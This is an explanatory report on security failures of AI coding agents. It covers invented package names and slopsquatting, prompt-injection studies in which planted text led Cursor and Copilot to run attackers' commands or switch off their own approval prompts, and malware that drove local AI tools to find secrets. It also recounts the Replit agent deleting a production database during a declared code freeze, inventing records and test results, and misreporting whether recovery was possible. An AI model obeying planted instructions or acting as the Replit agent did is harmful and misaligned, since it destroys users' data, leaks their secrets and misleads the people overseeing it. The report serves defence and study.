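# Security incidents and failures of AI coding agents, from invented package names to deleted databases

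## Invented package names and how attackers can use them

AI coding tools first reached most programmers as coding assistants. An assistant proposes code, and a person decides whether to use it. Coding agents can also edit files, run commands and call outside services themselves to finish a task. How much an agent can do on a given computer depends on its permissions, meaning the actions that the surrounding system technically allows. Telling an agent not to delete anything doesn't change its permissions, so if it has a password that allows deletion, it can still delete.

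Much of this work touches packages and databases. A package is a reusable piece of software that a program downloads by name and installs. Packages are stored in public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either one under any unused name, and nobody reviews a first upload. A database holds an application's data. Programmers usually keep the production database, which holds the live data that users depend on, apart from a development database, which holds a copy or test data for trying things out. A mistake that might take an afternoon to fix in the development database can destroy customers' records in production.

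AI coding models have named packages that do not exist, outsiders have steered agents with planted text, and agents have destroyed data without any attacker's help. The invented packages came first, when most tools could still only make suggestions.

### From an invented name to running code

A language model writes code by predicting which text is likely to come next. Unless somebody connects it to a package registry, it can't check that a package exists, so it produces real names and plausible invented ones in the same way. Researchers call an invented name a package hallucination. An unregistered name does little damage, because the install command fails with an error and the programmer tries something else, but the name can cause harm if a stranger registers it first.

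This attack got its name, slopsquatting, in April 2025. Andrew Nesbitt, a developer who writes about package management, was discussing registries' logs of requests for nonexistent packages with Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation. Such a log is effectively a list of names worth registering. Larson suggested the word, which combines "slop", meaning careless AI output, with "squatting", meaning occupying a name that other people will want. Nesbitt then posted it online.

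Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, divides the attack into six stages. The attacker asks one or more models programming questions, notes which package names in the answers are missing from the registry, and uploads a harmful package under one of those names. Later, a programmer asks the same model, or a related one, a similar question and gets an answer containing the invented name. The programmer's package manager, the program that fetches packages, installs the attacker's package, and the attacker's code runs. The attacker never contacts the victim or tampers with the model. Uploading the package is free, and Churilov estimates that querying five models on a large scale costs about $1,160.

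Installing an npm package can run its code, because the package can include scripts that npm executes during installation. Koi Security (2025) described packages whose scripts started their code before the installation had finished, with no prompt or warning. This happens even if the harmful package is only a dependency of a dependency. The code has the permissions of whoever started the installation, which on a programmer's machine often include access to the keys to source code and cloud accounts. A person using a coding assistant types the install command and might pause over an odd name, but a coding agent with permission to run commands can install the package by itself.

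Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, documented the problem in 2023 and later tested it by registering huggingface-cli, a name that models kept inventing, and uploading a harmless package under it. According to the security company Aikido, the package drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the install command into the introductory page of one of its projects. The test involved no attacker, but it showed that a name invented by a model could end up in a large company's documentation.

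### How often models invent names

In Lanyado's early tests, the share of invented packages was 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study presented at USENIX Security in 2025, found far lower rates for the same two models, 5.76% and 4.05%. In that study, 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. For the other half, a language model turned descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks.

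A program's import statements don't always show which packages it needs, because a module's name can differ from its package's name. For example, programmers install Pillow but import PIL. The team collected install commands from the outputs that included them, which were only 7% of the total. It also gave each code sample back to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code required, and separately asked the model which packages the original task would need. The team counted a name as invented if it was missing from a list of all PyPI and npm packages dated 10 January 2024.

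Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7% were invented, and these included 205,474 distinct names. Open models averaged 21.7% and commercial models 5.2%, though the only commercial models tested were three from OpenAI. The method misclassifies names in both directions. It counts an invented name as real if an attacker has already registered it. Conversely, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that modules shipped with a language, such as Python's math and json, do not appear in any registry, so a check against the registry alone marks them as inventions. In their own measurements, this mistake inflated Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points.

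An attacker cares more about whether a particular invented name will recur than about the overall rate of invention. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name returned in all ten repeats for 43% of the prompts and never returned for 39%. Many invented names are therefore predictable, and an attacker can identify them by repeating the prompts. Few of the names look like typing errors. Nearly half of the invented Python names differed from the closest real package by six or more characters. Of the distinct names, 81% came from only one of the 16 models.

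Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, collecting 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. Those were based on outdated package lists and wrongly included the module names of real packages among the invented names. Correcting this lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. For the new version, Churilov checked each name against the live registries by two separate methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

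| Model | Invented share of package references | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The gap between the best open and commercial models has closed. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, has a rate similar to those of the commercial models. The best rate has hardly changed since the 2024 study, where GPT-4 Turbo's was 3.59%. The two studies are only loosely comparable, though, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements and did not ask the models for lists of packages.

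All five models invented the same 104 names. A single harmful package under one of these names could reach users of four AI companies' models if the registry lets an outsider register it. Outsiders can't register some of the names. For example, four of the 16 npm names are in a namespace that belongs to the makers of the Ember framework.

Churilov also found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered in the roughly six months since April. One of the 25 packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Churilov had accidentally put the list of shared names online from the end of April until November, which allowed a comparison between published and unpublished names. Published names were not registered more often, at 1 of 104 against 24 of 2,178. The numbers are too small to settle much, because the test could only have detected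 a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more. It is more worrying that the models still suggest at least 23 other names whose packages the registries had already removed as malware.

The most important limit of these figures is that Churilov tested models that answered from memory. An agent that looks names up before it installs anything might invent far fewer, or none, so the figures don't measure agents' error rates. They also don't cover any model released after March 2026. The prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have entered the models' training data, which would make the rates too low. GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for 31.5% of prompts, which explains why it has the highest rate per reference and the lowest per answer.

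Claude Haiku 4.5 put an invented name in 2.34% of its answers. At that rate, somebody who sends 100 independent prompts has about a 91% chance of receiving at least one invented name (1 − 0.9766^100). If 1.1% of invented names get registered, as in Churilov's data, the chance of receiving a registered one is roughly one in 3,900 per prompt (0.0234 × 0.011).

That figure could be far too low or far too high. It assumes that all invented names are equally common, but a sensible attacker registers the ones that models repeat most, which would make encounters more frequent. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so a registration does not show malice. The same calculation gives about one prompt in 97,500 if it includes only the one name known to have carried malware.

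### Cases outside the laboratory

Reports of slopsquatting in the wild call for caution because a package name seldom reveals its origin. The best-traced case is the npm name react-codeshift. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026), a researcher at Aikido, traced it to 47 AI-written "skills" (text files with directions for coding agents) that somebody uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2025. At least two of them contained a command that fetches and runs react-codeshift, a package that had never existed. The name blends two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other users copied the files, one translated them into Japanese, and the command eventually appeared in 237 repositories.

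Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift on 14 January 2026 and uploaded an empty package. New npm packages usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and security scanners, and then none. This one kept getting between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following the skill files, which is plausible, though download counts don't show who downloaded the package. No attacker ever held the name, so this was a near miss, but it shows how an invented name can reach agents with permission to run commands, through files that people copied without checking.

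In October 2025, Koi Security gave the name PhantomRaven to a campaign of 126 npm packages that appeared harmful and had more than 86,000 downloads in total. Each package contained a harmless greeting and a dependency hosted on the operator's server, from which npm fetched the real code at installation. Koi Security classed the campaign as slopsquatting because many of the package names were shortened forms of real ones, which a model might suggest. But a person who forgot a prefix would type the same name. Koi Security also says it found people who had installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but it publishes no model output or victim's account to support this.

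The intent behind PhantomRaven is disputed. Misal and Raj (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, traced 88 more packages to the same operator. The operator then contacted Endor Labs and described the project as security research meant to show organisations that they were vulnerable. Endor Labs had already objected that the packages gathered far more data than a test needs, gave no sign of being research and came from a rotating set of accounts. It also concluded that no passwords or keys appear to have left the affected machines, whereas Koi Security had reported that credentials were stolen.

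The term "slopsquatting" fits a campaign from August 2026 even less well. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* uses it in the title, but its opening paragraph leaves open whether the names were generated at random. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the group's researcher Paul McCarty expressing the same reservation. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes names assembled automatically from a few recurring terms. Scripts name packages this way, and the pattern is no evidence that a model ever suggested the names. The packages did contain malware, and according to OpenSourceMalware it started as soon as a program loaded the package. It needed no installation script, so a setting that blocks such scripts would not have stopped it.

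The remaining candidate is the one name in Churilov's data that somebody registered with malware after the models had produced it. It fits the pattern of slopsquatting better than any of the campaigns, but nothing shows that the uploader got the name from a model or that anyone installed the package on a model's advice. The individual steps of slopsquatting have all occurred, but no complete attack with a known victim has been documented.

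### What defences achieve

Checking that a package exists before installing it offers no protection once an attacker has registered the invented name, because the check then passes. Spracklen and colleagues rejected it as a defence for that reason. An agent that looks up package names has the same weakness. The lookup prevents failed installations but doesn't stop the agent from installing the attacker's package.

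Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore added a second test to the existence check. Their detector scores existing packages on their name, their number of maintainers and whether they link to a GitHub page. It flagged 179 package recommendations, half of them for names already on PyPI, which an existence check alone would have passed. Not all of those were attackers' packages, since the paper connects one of the flagged names with Mozilla. The detector draws 82% of its signal from the maintainer count and the GitHub link, both of which an attacker could supply. In tests with small models and 300 prompts, many of them deliberately misleading, 76% of runs ended with code containing no flagged package.

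Another approach prevents the model from writing an invented name. A model produces text in short pieces called tokens, choosing each from a ranked set of candidates. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that detects the start of an install command and then blocks every token that could not lead to a name on an approved list. Across five models, it reduced the rate of invented names in install commands to zero and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per answer. The method only guarantees that a name is on the list, so if the list is a copy of the whole registry, a harmful package registered before the copy was made still counts as valid. The method also needs control over how the model picks its tokens, which customers of a hosted commercial model generally lack.

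Other defences reduce the rate of invented packages but do not eliminate it. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one small model on answers free of invented packages, which cut its rate from 16.1% to 2.7% but also halved its score on a standard coding test, from 51.4% to 25.3%. Supplying the model with real package names before it answers harms the model less but is less reliable. When Djire and colleagues tried this with eight small open models in four programming languages, the rate fell in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language.

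An invented name can also come from the request rather than the model, as it did with react-codeshift, and models handle these cases much worse. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked 17 open models to write code with packages that do not exist. The largest, DeepSeek V3.2, went along with all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, even though it had invented fewer than 5% of its package references in Churilov's test. Models caught misspelled names 86% of the time but accepted 94% of the correctly spelled fictional ones. Agents also read project files, documentation and skills, any of which could contain a nonexistent package name.

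A list of approved packages, enforced outside the model, protects against both routes. If an agent's permissions let it install only packages on that list, it can't install a package with an invented name, no matter who has registered that name. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt, because somebody has to keep them up to date and new packages must wait for approval.

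## Planted instructions that turn coding agents against their users

Coding agents got the command that fetched react-codeshift from text files they read. Nobody appears to have meant harm, but an attacker can use the same route on purpose. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI will read, and the AI follows it as if it were an instruction from its user.

### How planted text becomes a command

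A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. For a coding agent, this sequence holds the standing instructions from the product's maker, the user's request and everything the agent has read so far, such as source code, bug reports, web pages and the output of earlier commands. The product can put labels around text from outside, but the labels are tokens too, and how much weight the model gives them depends on its training. Database software solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no second channel. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that the fault lies in the architecture and that filtering out suspicious wording can't repair it.

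An attacker plants an instruction where a coding agent will read it, such as in a file in a public repository (a project's shared store of code), an issue (a bug report or request that users post there) or a web page. The instruction needs no program code, and neutral technical wording can make it look like one of the project's requirements. Later, a developer asks the agent for something routine, such as tidying up the code, and the agent reads the planted text along with the project's files. If the model treats that text as part of the job, it writes a command to carry out the instruction, and the agent runs it. Like the code in a harmful package, the command runs with the developer's permissions, so it can collect passwords and cloud keys and send them elsewhere.

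The developer doesn't have to open the planted text or even know it exists. In versions of Cursor before 2.0, according to Liu and colleagues, visiting a web page with hidden instructions could lead the agent to run commands without approval. Researchers have kept finding new ways to attack these agents. In June, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on Tenet Security's work on attacks that could trick agents into running an attacker's code. A month later, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) described how hidden text in Microsoft's platform for managing software projects could make an agent fetch sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

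### Success rates in 2025 products

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks worked on two popular coding agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Their test system, AIShellJack, has 314 attack texts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real intruders use. The team planted each text in a coding rule file, which tells an agent about a project's style and design. Developers often download such files from strangers. AIShellJack then prompted the agent to reorganise the code of a real open-source project and recorded every command the agent ran. The table gives the results for one TypeScript project.

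| Product and model, mid-2025 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

On the other four projects, the team tested only Cursor with automatic model selection. This setup's rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across all five projects.

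An attack counted as a success if the agent ran a command that matched the aim of the planted text, even if the command didn't fully achieve it. A program judged the results, and two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 by hand. They agreed with the program in 99.1% of cases and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything intended. If that share holds for the first row of the table, about 75% of all attacks in that row did everything intended.

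Many of the attack texts asked for something developers do all the time, such as listing the computer's settings, so the 84% figure also isn't the success rate for attempted thefts. Attacks that only gathered such information succeeded 91.1% of the time with Cursor's automatic choice of model, compared with 55.6% for those that sent data out of the computer, of which there were only nine.

The team switched off all approval prompts, as many but not all developers do. It removed openly hostile words from the attack texts but did not try to disguise them in sophisticated ways. The wording of the planted text greatly affected the results. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, some ways of presenting the same instructions succeeded 19 times, while another never succeeded. Changing the developer's request had little effect.

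The surrounding product matters as well as the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the planted text far more often in Cursor than in Copilot, where 44.9% of runs contained only harmless commands. The study can't explain the difference, because both products are closed.

Blocking the agent's access to the command line would not have been enough, because the agent can also write a harmful command into the project's code, and the command then runs when a developer runs the program. In a further test, Liu and colleagues changed the planted text to request this, and the agent complied in 277 of 314 cases.

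### Settings files and ordinary editor features

Several flaws from 2025 show how permission to write a file can become permission to run a program. Each has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of security flaws.

Cursor can connect its agent to outside services through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A settings file lists the connections and the programs that Cursor should start for them. According to *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, Cursor asked for approval before its agent edited an existing file of this type but not before the agent created a new one. Planted text could therefore make the agent create the file, and Cursor would start the program named in it without the agent having to ask for permission to run a command.

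Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, said in SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* that Cursor saved the agent's suggested changes and acted on them before the user could accept or reject them. Cursor still asked the user, but the answer had no effect. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9, according to INCIBE, or 1.3, according to SecurityWeek.

Copilot's flaw, CVE-2025-53773, let the agent remove its own restrictions. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post by one of the researchers who found the flaw, explains that the agent could change files in the project folder without approval, including one with a setting that turned off every approval prompt. Planted text could make the agent change that setting and then run whatever commands the attacker wanted. The researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August.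 An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), listed no known exploitation as of 13 August.

In November the security researcher Ari Marzouk announced a way around that fix and said that Microsoft had fixed the bypass too. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces his post.

In December 2025 Marzouk published more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools under the name IDEsaster. (An IDE is a program for writing and testing code.) The Hacker News reports that 24 of them have CVE numbers and that Marzouk found working attacks on every AI-equipped editor tested. The attacks used long-standing editor features. For example, a data file can give a web address for a description of its format, which the editor fetches automatically. An agent that had read a secret could write a file with the secret built into such an address, and the editor's request would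 then send the secret to the attacker's server.

Other attacks changed the setting for which program the editor uses to check code, so that the editor ran the attacker's program instead. These attacks required an agent that could write files without approval, which was the default inside the project folder. According to Marzouk, the makers regarded old features as safe because they had been there so long. That was reasonable until agents could change the same settings after reading a stranger's text. Before then, only the developer could change them, and someone who already controls the computer gains nothing by choosing which program it runs.

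### Attacks on real users

Researchers demonstrated all of these flaws themselves, but in July 2025 an official release of Amazon's coding tool Q Developer included an attacker's prompt telling it to delete files and cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token, a kind of password for programs, with broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process included the code automatically. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July, the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July.

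AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says that a syntax error prevented the code from running and that it changed nothing on customers' systems. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* also reports AWS's statement that no customers lost data. Both claims rest on AWS's own investigation. If they are right, customers escaped harm because the attacker made a mistake. The release process had let the code through, and it remained available for six days.

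The next attack, on Nx, did reach users. Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installations a week. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, the attackers began with a pull request, a change that outsiders can propose to a public project. An automated script, with no language model involved, copied the request's title into a command line, so commands hidden in the title ran with the project's permissions. The attackers then stole the project's key for publishing on npm. On 26 August 2025 they released infected versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours.

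The malware searched each computer for secrets and posted them publicly on GitHub. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts.

The malware also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on each victim's computer. It ran any it found with approval prompts switched off and told them to list files likely to contain secrets. This added little to the harm. About half of the victims had one of these tools, and some were not set up to work. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs. The AI search produced stolen data in under a quarter of cases, and Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files the search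 yielded. Ordinary code in the malware had already collected the GitHub and npm tokens.

In both cases, the attacker broke in by conventional means and then tried to use an agent's permissions. The Amazon attacker put the prompt into the product, while the Nx malware was already running on the victims' computers and prompted the AI tools just as the user would. Neither case is a prompt injection in the strict sense, because no agent came across planted text while working on something else.

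Attackers have published harmful skills in public registries. Liu and colleagues cite a study by the security company Snyk, which scanned 3,984 skills and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. This is good evidence that attackers now write instructions for agents, but it doesn't show how many agents followed them.

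### Training, labels and protected settings

Makers of coding agents can label outside text as untrusted and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. This works only if the model has learned to respect the labels, so AI labs train models to ignore planted instructions. In 2025 this training had modest results. The Stack reports that GitHub's researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model in a set of test attacks but could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users still had to confirm the agent's actions.

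Resistance has improved greatly since then, at least in Anthropic's models. The best figure for coding comes from the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the report on the models' tests that accompanied their release. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate from the card of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the planted text in response to what the model does, and these tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports in the card itself that Mythos 5 had the lowest (best) score yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On coding safety tests, it came between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

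Anthropic's later and smaller models have also become more resistant to planted text. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* finds a further improvement, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is more resistant than Sonnet 4.6. The gains are largest outside coding. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, attacks on agents that use a web browser succeeded 80.41% of the time against Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards, and 0.68% against Mythos Preview.

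These rates are not directly comparable with the 41% to 84% from AIShellJack, because AIShellJack used fixed attack texts and tested complete products with their approval prompts turned off. These rates also cover only one company's models, while coding agents run on many others.

A persistent attacker can succeed even when the success rate is low. If each attempt has a 0.41% chance of success and attempts are independent, 200 attempts have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9959^200). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores one version of a text will often ignore the next. But an attacker can test versions privately against the same model, then publish the one that works where thousands of agents may read it. Wiz found that the Nx attackers used at least three different prompts in the packages released during those four hours, although one revision,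 apparently meant to make the request sound legitimate, led to more refusals.

Products can protect settings files without relying on the model's judgement. If the agent can't change any file that can start a program or turn off an approval prompt, planted text can't use those files to do either. But finding all of these files is difficult. By the time Microsoft asked for more information about the Copilot flaw, Embrace The Red had noticed other risky places, such as a file that defines automatic tasks. Its post also warns that an agent could overwrite the settings files of other agents in the same project.

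Amazon Q had a related flaw in 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically when a developer opened the project, if the developer had agreed to trust it. SC Media reports that AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April and released a fix on 12 May. The commands could run without a model processing them, so a model that ignored planted instructions would not have prevented the attack.

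## How Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database in July 2025

An agent can destroy data even when nobody has planted text for it to read. The best-known case happened in July 2025 on Replit, a website where people build and publish applications by describing them to a coding agent. Building software this way, while reading little or none of the code, is called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor who is not a programmer, tried it for more than a week and posted about it on X as he went. He founded SaaStr, a community for people starting online software businesses. Most of the public evidence about the deletion of his database comes from his posts and screenshots.

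### The events of 10 to 20 July

Lemkin started using Replit on 10 July, according to *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), which follows his posts day by day. He wanted a web application that would match founders with executives using a database of business contacts. On 12 July he blogged that he had made a prototype in a few hours and that publishing it was a "pure dopamine hit", as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

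The next day the application stopped working. Rebholz found that Lemkin was already complaining on 13 July that the agent had put invented people in the database and had overwritten the database without asking. By 16 July he had caught the agent making up test results from fixed values instead of using the real data. He kept using Replit and, on 17 July by The Register's dating, called it the most addictive app he had used since childhood. In three and a half days Replit had charged him $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he expected to spend about $8,000 a month at that rate.

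Lemkin soon wrote that the agent had spent the whole day hiding bugs with fake data and reports, and had misreported a unit test (an automatic check of one piece of code). Then he found that his production database was gone.

Accounts disagree about the dates. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the complaint about fake reports to 17 July, which it counts as Day 8, while The Register dates it to 18 July. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* says the deletion was discovered on Day 9. In his Day 9 post of 18 July, which appears in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin says the agent deleted the database at the end of the previous day. Rebholz says he was working past midnight. The night of 17 to 18 July fits these accounts best. Some headlines also misstate what was lost. Gil's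 article is titled *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, but its text reports that the agent deleted a database, not the code.

The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the agent's reply to Lemkin, and SaaStr repeats those figures in its own account. Lemkin described the application as a demo that contained real data, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. According to the agent's replies, he could not get the data back. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. heise also mentions about 100 hours of lost work, but SaaStr gives that figure as the time he had spent building.

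Lemkin then resumed work and tried to impose another code freeze. On 20 July he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on a service like Replit, and added that the agent had broken the new one seconds later. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that a unit test would run without deleting a database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly the same day, confirming that the agent had deleted production data and calling this "unacceptable".

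### Why the freeze did not hold

In July 2025 an application on Replit used one database for previews, tests and live use. *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, by Thom, explains that sharing one database made changes simpler but could cause trouble when an application went live. SaaStr says it never occurred to Lemkin's team that the preview and live versions might share a database. Some users had noticed and wanted two. One of them reports in a Replit forum thread, *Multiple Databases?*, that support staff said to set up a second project for production and copy the code across.

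heise describes screenshots in which the agent noted that the database appeared empty and then ran the command `npm run db:push`. A command with this name usually changes a database's tables to match the structure described in the code, and it can delete tables or columns that don't match. The agent's connection to the database allowed it to make such changes.

The sequence of events is still unclear. If the database was empty when the agent checked it, the command cannot have emptied it. Lemkin's first angry post also suggested that the data might have vanished between two of his sessions. Alternatively, a faulty query may have returned nothing from a full database before the command deleted the data. In his reply, Masad confirmed that the agent deleted the data but did not name the command. A log of what the database received would resolve this, but only the screenshots are public.

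Lemkin had declared a code freeze before the deletion. A software company can enforce a freeze by making the system that stores its code refuse changes and by withdrawing passwords for the production database, but Lemkin's freeze consisted only of written instructions. He typed it into the chat, and replit.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, required it to get explicit permission before making any changes and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capitals about the freeze. The Register quotes the same number just after describing some invented records, so the warnings may have been about those records instead.

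Lemkin's repeated instruction could make a forbidden command less likely but could not block it. A read-only database account can, because the database rejects any deletion command sent through it, whether or not the model follows its instructions. Replit already required a user to press "Deploy" before new code went live, but the shared database had no such step, so the agent's changes reached live data at once.

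### The agent's explanations

News reports often quoted the agent's statement that it had "panicked". The exchange in Tom's Hardware shows how Lemkin's questions prompted such statements. He asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it agreed with every part of the question. At his request, it also rated the severity of the incident at 95 out of 100. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even had the agent write an apology letter to Replit's support team, and argues that forcing a model to admit mistakes is a bad idea.

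A model writes a confession like this after the event, from the conversation so far and from patterns learned in training. It can correctly repeat details from the conversation, such as the name of a command, but it has no record of a past state of mind. People often say they "panicked" when they explain a mistake, and that alone can lead a model to produce the word. Other parts of the confession were wrong. Fortune quotes the agent as saying that it had destroyed "months of work", although the project was little more than a week old.

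The agent's advice about recovery was also wrong. According to Lemkin, it said that rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of this one. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which plausibly explains the claim about rollback. Replit (2025) had announced a "time travel" feature for earlier versions of an application only in May. Neon, which provided the underlying technology, said that each checkpoint saved both code and data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic also released in May, so their training data is very unlikely to have covered the feature. Without the documentation, the agent's answer could only be a guess, and many databases have no simple way to undo a deletion.

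Missing documentation is a weaker explanation for the agent's claim that it had destroyed all versions, because that claim was about its own actions, and it does not explain the made-up test results at all. Lemkin called all of this lying, though the published screenshots cannot show that the agent knew the truth and meant to deceive. He later put the word in quotation marks, telling Fortune that all AIs "lie" and that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the database. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he suggests that agents say whatever will make the user happy. This could explain a false report that the tests had passed, but hardly why the agent would tell a user that his data was gone for good.

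Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, treats the agent's bad advice and the deletion as two failures, which need different remedies. Separate databases would have protected the records, but they would not have stopped the agent from giving false advice about another loss. A user who believed that advice might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

The agent also filled a database with about 4,000 fictional people, but it did not do so to conceal the deletion. Lemkin was complaining about invented people by 13 July, at least four days earlier. His complaint about fake reports concerned bugs, and he made it before he found the database gone. Many accounts nevertheless describe the invented people as part of a cover-up. SFist (2025), for example, writes that the agent tried to hide the incident by fabricating reports and user data. Invented records are still a serious fault, because they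 can make a broken application look as if it works.

### What Replit promised and what it delivered

In his reply of 20 July, Masad promised separate databases, easier restoration, documentation access for the agent and a mode for planning without making changes. NDTV also quotes him promising to refund Lemkin and conduct a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

Replit announced the separate databases on 21 July. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) describes the launch as a beta for new applications, with existing ones to follow automatically. Under the old system, copying an application also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy used the same data. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026.

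By 29 July, Replit had made the agent better at consulting documentation before answering, according to Plushcap. The planning mode took longer, and Sawers (2026) lists an article about it dated 1 October 2025. In this mode, users can discuss and outline work without the agent changing their code. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Users have to leave the mode to get anything built, and the agent can then change whatever its permissions allow again.

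Users could already restore earlier versions when the deletion happened, so Masad was promising an improvement. In 2025 a rollback also reverted the database. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database alone unless the user selects it, and this option covers only the development database. Users restore the production database separately, to a chosen point in time. This is sensible, because undoing a week of programming should not erase a week of customers' orders. But the one-click restore of an entire project, which Masad described in July 2025, no longer includes live data such as Lemkin's.

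In December 2025, Replit engineers Connor Brewster and Luis Héctor Chávez published a technical account of the storage system behind these functions. Devarajan's *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* describes the system as what makes an agent's work isolated and reversible.

It is unclear whether Lemkin got his refund, as SaaStr's detailed account of Replit's response does not mention it. No separate postmortem seems to have appeared. The closest document from the company is *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a 589-word post that refers to Lemkin's case and presents the new features. Masad also gave Fast Company an exclusive interview about what had "really happened". According to the interview's opening, as reproduced in blogs.ua.es' *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the incident was not a catastrophic software failure and Replit was able to recover the data.

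### The database design in December 2026

Today every Replit application has a development database, and a published one normally gets its own production database. The code finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which contains an address and a password. This setting points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published application, so the same code can run in both places while the agent works only on the development data.

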